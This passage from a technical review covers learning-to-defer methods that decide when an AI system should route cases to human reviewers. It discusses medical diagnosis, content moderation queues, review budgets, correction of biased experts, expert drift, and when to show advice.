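The proofs limit the size of the symptoms and weights, so they only cover problems where every patient's risk is between 27% and 73%. Each untested patient then has at least a 27% chance of a wrong diagnosis, so even the baseline has to test at least 81% of patients to keep the average error rate at 5%. A hospital where symptoms clearly identify many healthy patients could skip far more tests, but the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

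### When reviews also train the model

The system can use labels to train its model as well as to evaluate a fixed one. *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) studies a system that reviews a junior doctor's diagnoses. For each patient, the system can accept the diagnosis, replace it with the model's, or pay for a senior doctor's opinion. Only the senior doctor's opinion provides a label, and the model learns only from these labels.

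Standard bandit algorithms explore badly here because two of the three options, the junior doctor and the model, provide no information about the right answer. Random exploration wastes many trials on those two, and optimism about them leads to fewer requests for the senior doctor. *Thompson sampling*, which picks one plausible version of the model at random and acts on it, can settle on a diagnosis without producing any evidence about it. Even asking the senior doctor at random is inefficient, because some patients' labels are much more informative than others'.

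Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, reduces the set penalty for requesting a label according to how much the model would learn from it. Suppose the model gives two patients an even chance of dementia. For the first, every plausible version of the model gives a probability of 50%, so the outcome is inherently uncertain and the model would learn little from one more label. For the second, half of the versions predict 0% and half predict 100%, so the label would rule out half of them. UMPIRE reduces the penalty only for the second patient. The reductions shrink as the model learns, until the system asks only when a request is worth the full penalty.

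UMPIRE had the lowest regret on all six datasets, which included patient records for Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis. On the Alzheimer's data, with 2,000 patients per run, it accepted 90 wrong diagnoses on average, compared with 128 for a rule that asked equally often but at random. Choosing which patients to ask about therefore matters. The evidence for UMPIRE's low regret comes from these experiments, which simulated the junior doctor by changing correct answers at random. The main theorem bounds how much a single label can be expected to improve the model, but it doesn't bound total regret.

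Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, prove regret bounds for a system that starts with no model. They represent each question as a point in space and assume that questions with the same correct answer fill a convex region with flat sides. The system can ask an expert for the answer or guess, but it gets no feedback on its guesses.

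The cautious algorithm, CHC, predicts only when the expert's earlier labels leave no doubt. For a one-dimensional example, imagine a help desk that scores each request from 0 to 1, with billing problems below some unknown boundary and technical problems above it. If the expert has labelled requests at 0.1 and 0.4 as billing and at 0.7 and 0.9 as technical, a request at 0.3 must be about billing. One at 0.55 could be either, so CHC sends it to the expert. Each expert answer inside the uncertain gap shrinks it, and over 10,000 requests CHC needs at most 37 expert answers on average.

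In one dimension, this logarithmic growth is the best possible rate. With d dimensions, the bound grows as (log T)^d, and the algorithm needs a number of examples exponential in d before it can guess often. Modern language systems represent a question with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so CHC would send nearly every question to a human. Réveillard and colleagues offer a second algorithm for shorter runs. It estimates the centre of each group of questions, then always guesses the group with the nearest centre. Its bound depends on the number of groups instead of T, but the groups must be compact and far apart.

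For practical use, the researchers propose GHC, which also guesses when a question is much closer to one labelled group than to any other. On Quora questions in 1,103 groups, it had lower regret than the centre-based algorithm and two older methods. With the rewards the researchers chose for this test, guessing was worthwhile if it was right more than 82% of the time. However, they also tried several thresholds for "much closer" and picked the one that performed best, and GHC has no regret bound. The threshold would be hard to choose in a live system, which gets no feedback on its guesses.

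### If the reviewer can be wrong

All five methods treat the reviewer's answer as the truth. That is reasonable when "review" means a definitive laboratory test, but much less so when it means human judgement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, for example, crowd workers judged between 64% and 93% of biomedical passages correctly.

When the reviewer can be wrong, further reviews no longer correct a learner's undue distrust of the model. Suppose the model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the reviewer is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 74% of cases, so a learner that treats the reviewer's answers as correct estimates the model's accuracy at 74%, just below the 75% threshold. KL-PBD would then review every case forever. Its expected loss per case would be 0.35 (0.25 for the review and 0.10 for the reviewer's mistakes), compared with 0.20 for accepting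 the model's answers. The difference of 0.15 per case is as large as in the greedy trap, and more labels won't reduce it.

When the model is fixed and review is immediate, the bias always favours reviewing. A review improves a decision only when the reviewer disagrees with the model and is right. But the learner counts every disagreement as a model mistake that the review fixed, so it overestimates the benefit.

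SCOUT's error limit would also weaken, because it counts every tested patient as correctly diagnosed. If the test is wrong 5% of the time and the hospital tests 81% of patients, testing adds about four percentage points of errors, so the real error rate could be about 9% under a limit of 5%.

Wrong labels can also lead a system to rely too much on a model built from them. Suppose the boundary between billing and technical requests is at 0.5 and the expert mistakenly labels a request at 0.65 as billing. CHC then classifies every request between 0.5 and 0.65 as billing without asking the expert, so it never collects the labels that would expose the mistake. Gangrade and colleagues' original elimination rule is also sensitive to wrong labels. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect candidate that never abstains has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 reviews. Allowing for some errors,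 as they did in their experiments, would help, but they didn't analyse this theoretically.

In one synthetic test, Jarrett and colleagues made the expert's answers more random, and UMPIRE's advantage shrank. They still counted every expert answer as correct, so the test shows the effect of unpredictable answers but not of wrong ones.

Some research on *active learning*, where a system chooses which examples a person should label, goes further by allowing for imperfect labellers. *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels* (2023) notes that most active learning work also assumes a perfect labeller, but lists several exceptions, including one with a labeller who is wrong with a fixed probability. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) allows the labeller to give wrong answers or decline to answer. If people decline more often as cases get closer to the boundary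 between two classes, the algorithm can locate the boundary from the refusals, without relying on the noisy labels. A router could benefit in the same way from reviewers who admit when they are unsure. But evaluations in active learning usually cover only the final model, so the guarantees don't limit the mistakes that a live router makes while it learns.

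## Limited human review time

In most of the methods so far, the cost of asking a human was a number that someone chose, such as 0.05 or 0.3 of a mistake. When reviewers have more cases than they can handle, a review really costs whatever they could have achieved with the same time on another case. Suppose that a forum receives these (invented) messages every day:

| Kind of message | Messages | Minutes per review | Mistakes avoided per review | Mistakes avoided per hour |
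|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 30 | 2 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Long arguments | 12 | 10 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Slang | 40 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

A moderator with one hour should spend all of it on the ironic messages, although reviewing a long argument avoids more than twice as many mistakes. With two hours, she can also review six of the arguments. An extra minute would then avoid another 0.05 mistakes, which is the *shadow price* of her time. The router should send her a message when

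(human's chance of being right) − (model's chance of being right) > price per minute × minutes needed.

This is the usual deferral rule, with c set by how busy the moderator is. When her time is valued at 0.05, ironic messages qualify for review because 0.20 is more than 0.10, and slang doesn't because 0.04 is less than 0.05. If she had more than three hours, she could review all the arguments, and the value of her time would fall to 0.04. A router that starts without this table has to learn that value as well as the accuracies.

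### A fixed budget

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) treats deferral as a contextual bandit problem with two actions, using the model or using the human, and a total budget B for T cases. Model decisions use none of the budget. Each human decision uses between 0 and 1 units of it, and the router may not know the amount in advance.

Their algorithm adapts one from *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015). After a short period of random choices, it predicts the human's reward, the model's reward and the human's cost from a weighted sum of the case's features. It takes the highest plausible value of each reward and the lowest plausible value of the cost, and defers if

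human's reward − (T/B) · γ · cost > model's reward.

Here (T/B) · γ is the price per unit of budget, with γ between 0 and 1. The algorithm raises γ whenever a case uses more than B/T, the average that the budget allows, and lowers it whenever a case uses less. Suppose the budget is a quarter of T and γ is 0.1. The price is then 0.4, so a review that uses 0.5 units of budget has to improve the expected reward by more than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the router defers too often, the price rises until the router defers less. Once the budget is nearly gone, the model decides all remaining cases.

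Reid and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best fixed rule that knows all the averages and stays within budget on average. With d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they bound the regret by

(OPT/B + 1) · d · √T

where OPT is the total reward of that best rule. If the budget is a fixed share of T, this is the usual √T rate. But the bound requires B to exceed about √d · T^(3/4), because a router with a small budget can't afford to learn much about the human. In their first simulation, with 20 features and 50,000 cases, that expression is about 15,000 and the budget was 8,000. The condition leaves out a constant, so this doesn't prove that the guarantee fails there, and the average regret per case did keep falling.

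Another simulation compared the algorithm with a rule that was given the model's expected reward on every case but no information about the human. The rule deferred to the human whenever that reward was below the best possible threshold. When the human was good exactly where the model was bad, the algorithm did little better than this rule. Its advantage was larger when the human's skill was unrelated to the model's, because it could also learn where the human was strong and which reviews were quick.

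The test with real people used data from 396 participants who each solved ten puzzles, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The "model" was a simple procedure that kept adding the item with the best ratio of value to weight and stopped after four items. The researchers chose it because it matched the participants' average but did well on different puzzles, so the test was set up to have complementarity. When the router deferred to a participant, the time that person had taken counted against the budget. With no limit on the budget, the router did clearly better than the participants or the procedure alone. Its regret grew roughly as t^(2/3), faster than the theory's √t, and was substantially higher when the budget was limited.

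The second test used 28,997 classifications of noisy photographs by 145 people. The router did worst with the weaker of two image models and human review limited to a quarter of the total time. People were often better than this model, so the router needed to fit in as many reviews as possible. It couldn't do this efficiently because many people took much longer than the median and it failed to predict how long each classification would take.

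All of these tests revealed how the model would have done on every case, including those sent to a human. That is realistic for investments, where anyone can later calculate what another portfolio would have earned, but not for moderation. The router also received each person's running averages for performance and time. A live system could compute those averages only from the cases it had sent to that person.

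DeSalvo and colleagues consider the assumption about weighted sums too restrictive and say that extending the method to several experts isn't straightforward. Reid and colleagues disagree about the extension, since the original algorithm already allows any number of actions and resources. They address the weighted-sum assumption with a version that learns its own features using neural networks, but their regret bound doesn't cover that version.

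### Posts that expire in the queue

A total budget for review time doesn't account for when reviewers are free or how long posts wait. A moderator can't save an idle hour at dawn for the evening rush, and a post she reviews tomorrow may already have done its harm. Lykouris and Weng (2024) model both problems in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

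In their model, the system sees only a post's type, such as text containing a certain word. Each post does a hidden amount of harm in every period it is online, and this amount is negative if the post is worth keeping. When a post arrives, the system immediately keeps or removes it and decides whether to queue it for review. Reviewers see the true harm and reverse the first decision if it was wrong. The number of reviewers changes over time, and each type of post has a lifetime, after which nobody views it.

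The value of reviewing a post depends on how widely harm varies among posts of its type. Suppose posts of one type do either 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good per minute, equally often. Without review, the system decides wrongly half the time and loses 0.1 per minute when it does, for an expected loss of 0.05. In another type, 60% of posts do 2 units of harm per minute and 40% do 1 unit of good. This type is clearly harmful on average, so the system removes its posts, but the expected loss from removing the good ones is 0.4 per minute. Reviewing the second type is therefore eight times as valuable, although a system that reviews borderline types would pick the first, because its average harm is zero.

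The loss that a review could avoid is therefore r · ℓ, where r is the expected loss per period from the better of keeping and removing, and ℓ is the post's lifetime. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, sends a post to the queue if

β · r · ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β is one divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. The queue acts as the price here, so nobody has to forecast arrivals or staffing. Reviewers then take the oldest post of whichever type has the largest product of queue length and review speed.

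To see the effect, suppose that one post arrives every minute and people view it for 100 minutes. Half of the posts do 1 unit of harm per minute and half do 1 unit of good, and the system can't tell which. A single reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a post each minute. An unreviewed post loses 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, and β is 0.1, so BACID adds a post whenever five or fewer are waiting. The average losses are:

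| Policy | Loss per minute |
|---|---|
| Half of the posts reviewed without any delay (benchmark) | 25 |
| AI only | 50 |
| Human only, oldest post first | approaches 50 |
| BACID | 28 |

Sending everything to the reviewer fails because the queue grows by about one post every two minutes. After 100 minutes, about 50 posts are waiting, and a new one will expire before its turn. From then on, she works constantly, but almost every post she reviews has already expired. Under BACID she is equally busy, but there are never more than six posts waiting, so the delays add only 3 to the loss.

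The human-only policy fails here because of the order of review. If the reviewer always took the newest post, the loss would be just over 25, slightly lower than BACID's. But reviewing in this order doesn't prioritize the posts that gain most from review, so it would do badly if the newest posts were often trivial.

Lykouris and Weng prove that the average regret of the AI-only and human-only policies can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime. A rule with fixed thresholds has the same weakness, because all the posts that arrive may fall outside them. BACID's average regret is at most of order

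w · √(K · longest lifetime) + K

where K is the number of types. The benchmark reviews posts without delay, but it has to fit the reviews within the capacity of periods of at most w, so w can be 1 if arrivals and staffing are steady. Making posts last four times as long then roughly doubles BACID's regret and quadruples that of the other two. No deterministic policy can guarantee a better rate than the square root of the lifetime.

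The regret doesn't vanish even when each type's harm is known, partly because the benchmark involves no waiting. KL-PBD is compared with a benchmark that includes waiting, so its regret measures only the loss from having to learn. In the tests on medical questions in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a rule that ignored the queue did as well as KL-PBD when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but KL-PBD had much lower regret when experts were slower.

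BACID keeps the queue short by leaving more posts to the AI and accepting the extra mistakes. An organisation that must meet a fixed safety standard may not be able to do this. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies a model whose reliability drifts, and suggests sending more cases to people during the drift and letting the queue grow temporarily. It also finds that when workload and drift are together too great, no policy can meet the standard without the queue growing forever. For example, if the standard required people to review 0.6 posts a minute and they could finish only 0.5, the queue would keep growing whatever order they reviewed the posts in.

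### Why optimism isn't enough

BACID requires the value of r for each type. When r is unknown, the obvious remedy is to use an optimistic estimate, the highest value that the reviews so far make plausible. KL-PBD explores in much the same way, but its language model is fixed, so labels can't improve the answers that nobody reviews. In moderation, by contrast, labels also help the system decide whether to keep or remove later posts of the same type.

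Lykouris and Weng illustrate the problem with an example of texts and videos. Half of the texts do 1 unit of harm per period and the other half do 1 unit of good. The system starts with this information about texts but with none about videos, 95% of which are harmful. Texts have a lifetime 96 times as long as videos, and the videos start to arrive only after many texts are waiting for review.

Suppose the lifetimes are 96,000 minutes for texts and 1,000 for videos. Reviewing a text avoids an expected loss of 48,000, while even the most optimistic estimate for a video is 1,000. BACID's rule therefore lets about 110 texts but at most three videos wait for review. If both take equally long to review, the reviewers always choose from the longer queue. Lykouris and Weng prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, they review no videos in T periods. Without labels, the system estimates the videos'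 average harm at zero and keeps them all.

Choosing a text for review is correct if the only aim is to fix the post under review. But keeping a video loses 0.95 per minute on average and removing it loses 0.05, so learning to remove videos would reduce the loss on each later video by 900. If one label were enough to teach this, the reduction would make up for the missed text review after 54 videos. The optimistic rule never includes this benefit, however high its estimate for the current video.

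### A separate queue for informative posts

Reserving some reviewers for labelling may leave them idle when few posts need labels and overloaded when many do. Lykouris and Weng's learning algorithm, OLBACID, instead adds a second queue that holds at most one post. When this queue is empty, a post enters it if the plausible range for its type's average harm extends clearly to both sides of zero, so it is not yet clear whether to keep or remove such posts. Reviewers take the post in this queue before any other. All other posts go through the optimistic version of BACID's rule.

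In the example, settling the question with the confidence OLBACID requires for a run of a million minutes would take roughly 140 video labels. If each label displaced a text review, it would take about 7,500 later videos for the benefit to make up for the lost reviews. The labels are therefore worth collecting for a common type of post, but not for one that is about to disappear.

OLBACID's regret bound is BACID's plus terms for learning, the slowest of which shrinks as

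K · (longest lifetime) / √T.

When there are few types and each is clearly harmful or clearly harmless on average, the bound reaches the best possible rate once T is about as large as the longest lifetime. If some averages are close to zero, T has to be about the longest lifetime raised to the power 1.5. For posts that last up to 10,000 minutes, T has to be about 10,000 minutes in the first case and a million minutes in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

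A large platform may have too many types of post to learn about each one separately. BACID would also underestimate the queue, because it counts only waiting posts of the same type, and thousands of types could each add a post. A third version, COLBACID, groups posts that take a similar time to review and counts all the waiting posts in a group together. It predicts harm from a weighted sum of each post's features. Its bound depends on the number of groups and features instead of the number of types.

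Lykouris and Weng simulated BACID over 500,000 periods with two types of post and changing review capacity. An average of 0.6 posts arrived per period and each reviewer could finish an average of 0.05, so reviewing everything would have taken 12 reviewers. BACID had substantially lower regret than rules that ignored the queue, even those that adjusted to changes in arrivals and capacity. In a second simulation, where the system had to learn how harmful posts were, optimism alone failed, as in the text and video example, and OLBACID did better. These results support the theory, but the simulated reviewers always judged harm correctly and the system was given how long each type of post would last.

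### Separate limits for each person

When several people share the work, each person's time has its own value, which depends on the other cases that person could take. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, and Ben has 90% and 60%. Giving Ana the first case and Ben the second yields an expected 1.55 correct decisions, while swapping them yields 1.80. A router that gives each case to the best available person as it arrives will choose the worse assignment.

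*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a separate workload limit for each expert and assigns cases using error estimates made in advance. This avoids experimenting on live cases. But if an expert improves, their new results won't affect which cases they get until someone updates the estimates.

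## Humans whose answers need correcting or whose behaviour changes

A router can choose badly even with an up-to-date record of an expert's accuracy. The record is a good guide only if the system uses the expert's answers unchanged and the expert keeps answering the same way. But some experts make errors that a system could predict and correct, and people learn, get tired and react to what software shows them.

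### Experts with predictable errors

Suppose a forecaster's temperatures are always 3 degrees too high, apart from random errors whose squares average 1. The system's own model has an average squared error of 4, and buying a forecast costs 0.5 on the same scale. If the system uses her forecast unchanged, its average loss, including the fee, is 9 + 1 + 0.5 = 10.5, so the router should never buy it. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces that loss to 1.5, which is below the model's 4, so the router should then always buy the forecast.

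Montreuil and colleagues present an algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, that learns such corrections while it learns which forecasts to buy. Before each purchase it fixes a correction rule, such as "subtract 3 degrees" or "move halfway back to the model's prediction". When the answer arrives, it applies the rule. If h is the model's own prediction and M is the expert's answer, the final prediction is

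M + Δ(M − h)

where Δ (delta) is the correction, which depends on how far the expert disagrees with the model. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial. Its four coefficients can shift an answer, rescale it, and treat large disagreements differently from small ones.

The algorithm fits one correction to each expert's own past answers and another to the answers of all the experts. It averages the two, giving more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. The shared correction helps with new experts, and the individual one is still available when an expert returns after an absence.

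Early results can make a useful expert look worse than the model. After a few purchases, the algorithm might be subtracting only 1 degree of the forecaster's 3-degree bias. Her forecast's total loss is then 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, which is still worse than the model's 4. A router that relies on these results stops buying her forecasts, so the correction never improves. Ordinary confidence bounds don't prevent this because they allow for random error but not for the remaining bias.

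The loss on each purchase includes an extra amount due to the unfinished correction. The algorithm can't observe that amount, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with high probability, its total grows only as the logarithm of the number of purchases. The algorithm uses this limit to widen its confidence bounds. It also gives less weight to results from purchases about which it knew little beforehand, since a biased result does the most damage there. It then scores each expert by

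model's estimated loss − estimated loss with the best correction − fee + bonus for uncertainty

and buys from the expert with the highest score, or from nobody if no score is above zero.

Over T rounds, the regret is at most of order √T · log T relative to a rule that knows all the averages and chooses the best expert and correction in each round, also before it sees the answer. This guarantee requires the outcome to arrive every round and not to depend on the purchase. Errors and disagreements must stay within known limits, and expected losses must be weighted sums of known features. For each expert, one fixed formula must give the best correction in every context. If the formulas are only approximately right, the bound gains terms that grow roughly in proportion to T.

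A person could easily break the requirement for a fixed formula. If the forecaster hears that her forecasts are 3 degrees too high and adjusts, the system will still subtract 3 degrees, making them 3 degrees too low. The algorithm gives old and new answers equal weight when it fits corrections, so after 100 biased forecasts it would take about 100 unbiased ones to halve the unwanted correction.

### What correction gained

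Montreuil and colleagues compared Response-Aware UCB with seven methods that use answers unchanged. The average costs, including fees, were:

| Data | Own model only | Best of the seven | Response-Aware UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.109 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Melbourne temperatures | 5.40 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| Jena temperatures | 4.18 | 4.02 | 3.73 |
| Delhi temperatures | 2.72 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

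It had the lowest cost on all four datasets, by 2% to 7%. A more ordinary confidence-bound router given the same corrections matched it on three datasets and did slightly worse on Delhi. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the answers, and the special weighting of early results made little difference. The researchers tuned the exploration settings on separate data instead of using the values from the proof, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the versions they tested.

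None of the experts was human. The synthetic and Melbourne experts were simulated, and the Melbourne ones were "sensors" that reported a distorted version of the true temperature. The Jena and Delhi experts were machine-learning models that did not change during the tests. The tests therefore support the method for stable errors, and stability is the property most in doubt with people.

A router trained on old records of raw accuracy would leave out a forecaster whose predictions are consistently 3 degrees too high. If the records include her forecasts and the actual temperatures, her error is easy to correct, because the weather doesn't depend on what she predicted. Correcting a doctor's treatment decisions is harder, because the records lack the outcomes of treatments the doctor didn't choose.

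### When the human is learning too

Doctors who receive automatic warnings of cardiac arrest have reported that learning to interpret them takes time. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, treat such cases as a problem with two learners who share a goal.

In each of T rounds, the machine receives some information, x, and sends the human a message. The human uses the message and some private information, z, to pick one of K actions. Both observe the action and its reward, which is between 0 and 1. The machine has N₁ policies for turning x into a message, and the human has N₂ policies for turning the message and z into an action. Neither has access to the other's policies, a condition Bordt and von Luxburg call *opacity*. Regret is the expected reward of the best pair of policies minus the reward the two receive.

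If there were no private information or opacity, they could keep the regret to at most

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of policies matters little here because each outcome is evidence about every policy that would have led to the same action.

Either private information or opacity can remove this advantage. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with either one, the worst-case regret is at least c√(TN₁) for some constant c, even with only two actions and a human who never changes her policy. In their proof, each of the machine's policies always sends one message that no other policy sends. In each round, the human's private information determines how she would respond to every possible message, but the machine sees only her response to the message it sent. It learns nothing about the other N₁ − 1 messages, so it has to try them one at a time, as in a bandit problem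 with N₁ arms.

Ordinary learning to defer avoids this difficulty. The human's policy is fixed, and the machine has only K + 1 possible messages, since it either announces one of the K decisions or defers. Many policies therefore send the same message on any given case, and one outcome is evidence about all of them. The regret is at most

√(8T(K + 1) ln N₁)

where T is the number of cases, K the number of possible decisions and N₁ the number of candidate rules, each combining a model with a router. For 10,000 yes-or-no cases, this is about 1,290 mistakes with a thousand candidates and 1,820 with a million. The same increase in candidates makes the worst-case limit for general advice 32 times as large. A fixed human has nothing to learn, so a 2 can replace the 8, which halves both figures.

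The bound still applies when the human has private information, because the router only needs to learn how well deferring turns out on average. But it no longer applies in general if the human is also learning. Both can still learn efficiently if the difference in reward between any two machine policies is the same whatever policy the human follows. A fixed rule for who decides which cases meets this condition, but Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the rule can't be learned while the two decision-makers are learning.

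An example adapted from Bordt and von Luxburg shows how hard it can be for a human and a machine to learn together. Suppose each has 100 policies. One pair of policies is right 70% of the time, and every other pair is right 50% of the time. While the human tries her policies at random, the machine's best policy is right 50.2% of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the rest. Bordt and von Luxburg conjecture that learning when to override a machine's yes-or-no recommendations is about as hard.

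They do give an algorithm that comes close to the general limit, in which the human tells the machine which policy to use in each round, but they acknowledge that no real person could do the calculations. A practical equivalent is to use old records to produce a shortlist of models, then run a controlled study to see which one works best with doctors. With five candidates, the factor √N₁ is only about 2.2. The records alone can't be used to tell which model works best if the doctors who made them never saw a machine's advice.

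### Accuracy that changes during the day

People's performance can also change without any learning. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine CIFAR-10H crowdworkers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. These cases show that large declines occur even in an easy task, but not how common they are.

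Suppose a model clears 78% of healthy mammograms all day, while radiologists clear more early in the morning than later. If half the cases arrive in each period and the radiologists average 77.2%, a router trained on pooled records would use the model for everything. A router that used the radiologists early and the model later would clear 80.4%. It could learn this pattern from old records only if they included the time or order of the cases.

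Mou and colleagues' router keeps a running memory of the session, including whether the expert's last known answer was right. In live use, it gets this information only from cases it defers to the expert. If it stops deferring after the expert makes a mistake, it can't observe that the expert has recovered, as a radiologist might after lunch, and must rely on patterns from its training data. Those data must include the expert's answer to every case, in order, which few organisations have.

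In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this router was more accurate than a standard one that did not account for time. The experts were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real crowdworkers. Dang and colleagues' online algorithm can also adapt to experts whose accuracy and availability drift. It doesn't need such training data, but it has to explore.

### Choosing what to show the human

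When a person must make every decision, a system can still choose what help to offer. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat each form of support as an action in a contextual bandit. Their tool, Modiste, can show a person nothing, a model's answer, or a summary of other people's answers. It estimates how often this person errs with each form of support on similar cases, then picks the one with the lowest estimate, allowing for some exploration. It starts with no data about the person and must learn from 60 to 100 decisions, which take 20 to 40 minutes.

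Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on 80 people. In the image test, with 30 participants, the version that averages results over similar past cases led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed form of support. It also beat a policy based on what had worked for most people in a pilot study. However, only five people used each version, and the researchers had reduced the differences between individuals by corrupting the images of certain animals for each form of support. The best support therefore depended mainly on the animal, so this is better evidence for matching support to cases than for matching it to people.

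The other 50 participants answered questions on four school and university subjects, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. Modiste's users did better than people working alone, but no better than people who always saw the model's answers. The model was weak only at elementary mathematics, which current models do well, so hiding a current model's answers would probably help even less.

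Modiste showed participants after every question whether they and the support had been right, so that they could learn when to rely on it. But its estimates treat a person's response to support as fixed. If someone needs twenty questions to learn when to trust the model, the early results will make the model's help look less useful than it will become. The forecaster's help is likewise underestimated while the correction is unfinished.

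A system can also limit the human's options. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which players fight a wildfire by choosing which burning area to treat. An AI scores every possible move from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only moves that score within ε (epsilon) of the best. The player has essentially no choice when ε is zero and can make any move when it is one. Some randomness is added to the scores so that the average result changes gradually with ε, which lets the paper's bandit algorithm test a few values, discard the ranges that do clearly worse, and search the rest more finely.

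In a study with 1,600 people, players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI alone. The second gain is smaller but more impressive, because the AI was far better than unaided players. The players also didn't have to work out when to trust the AI. The method still assumes that the way people choose from a given set of moves stays fixed while the system searches for the best ε.

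### Advice that people didn't ask for

Old records of unaided decisions show which cases people find hard, but not whether advice would help with them. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing information on a case as

(chance of a human error without it) − (chance of a human error with it).

The system should withhold advice that would raise the chance of error, say from 30% to 35%, even when the case is hard. Showing advice that lowers the chance from 20% to 5% reduces it by 15 percentage points. If there is a limit on how often the system can show advice, the best policy shows it in the cases where it reduces the chance of error the most.

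The researchers estimated these values from recorded decisions, some made with a model's help and some without. For emails that might be fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without help and 76% when they always saw the model's answer. The learned policy reached about 81% when it could show advice on at most 30% of cases. A policy that showed advice whenever the model was uncertain never did better than showing no advice, because advice doesn't necessarily help on hard cases. On noisy photographs, advice was generally useful and raised accuracy from 77% to 85%. The learned policy reached 86% when it could show advice on up to 90% of them.

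Errors in the estimates can make the policy worse than never showing anything, although Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can get. The method also assumes that advice on one case doesn't affect the next decision, which would be false if a person ignored a suggestion after seeing a bad one.

They then compared the learned policy with letting people request advice themselves, in two studies with 545 participants in total. On photographs, people were right 80% of the time if the policy decided when to show advice and 77% if they decided for themselves, a statistically significant difference. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is no real difference. People followed advice on emails 85% of the time when the policy showed it, while those who had requested advice on the same set of emails followed it 96% of the time.

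If the email participants had always accepted the advice the policy showed them, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 82%. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value advice more when they have asked for it. Another possibility is that people ask when they are unsure, and so have less reason to reject the answer. The studies weren't designed to separate these explanations.

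Either explanation would cause problems for a system trained on records in which people chose when to ask. If people asked mainly about cases they found hard, they will have made more mistakes on those cases, and the advice may look harmful even if it helped. People in these records will also have followed advice more often than they would follow advice they hadn't requested.
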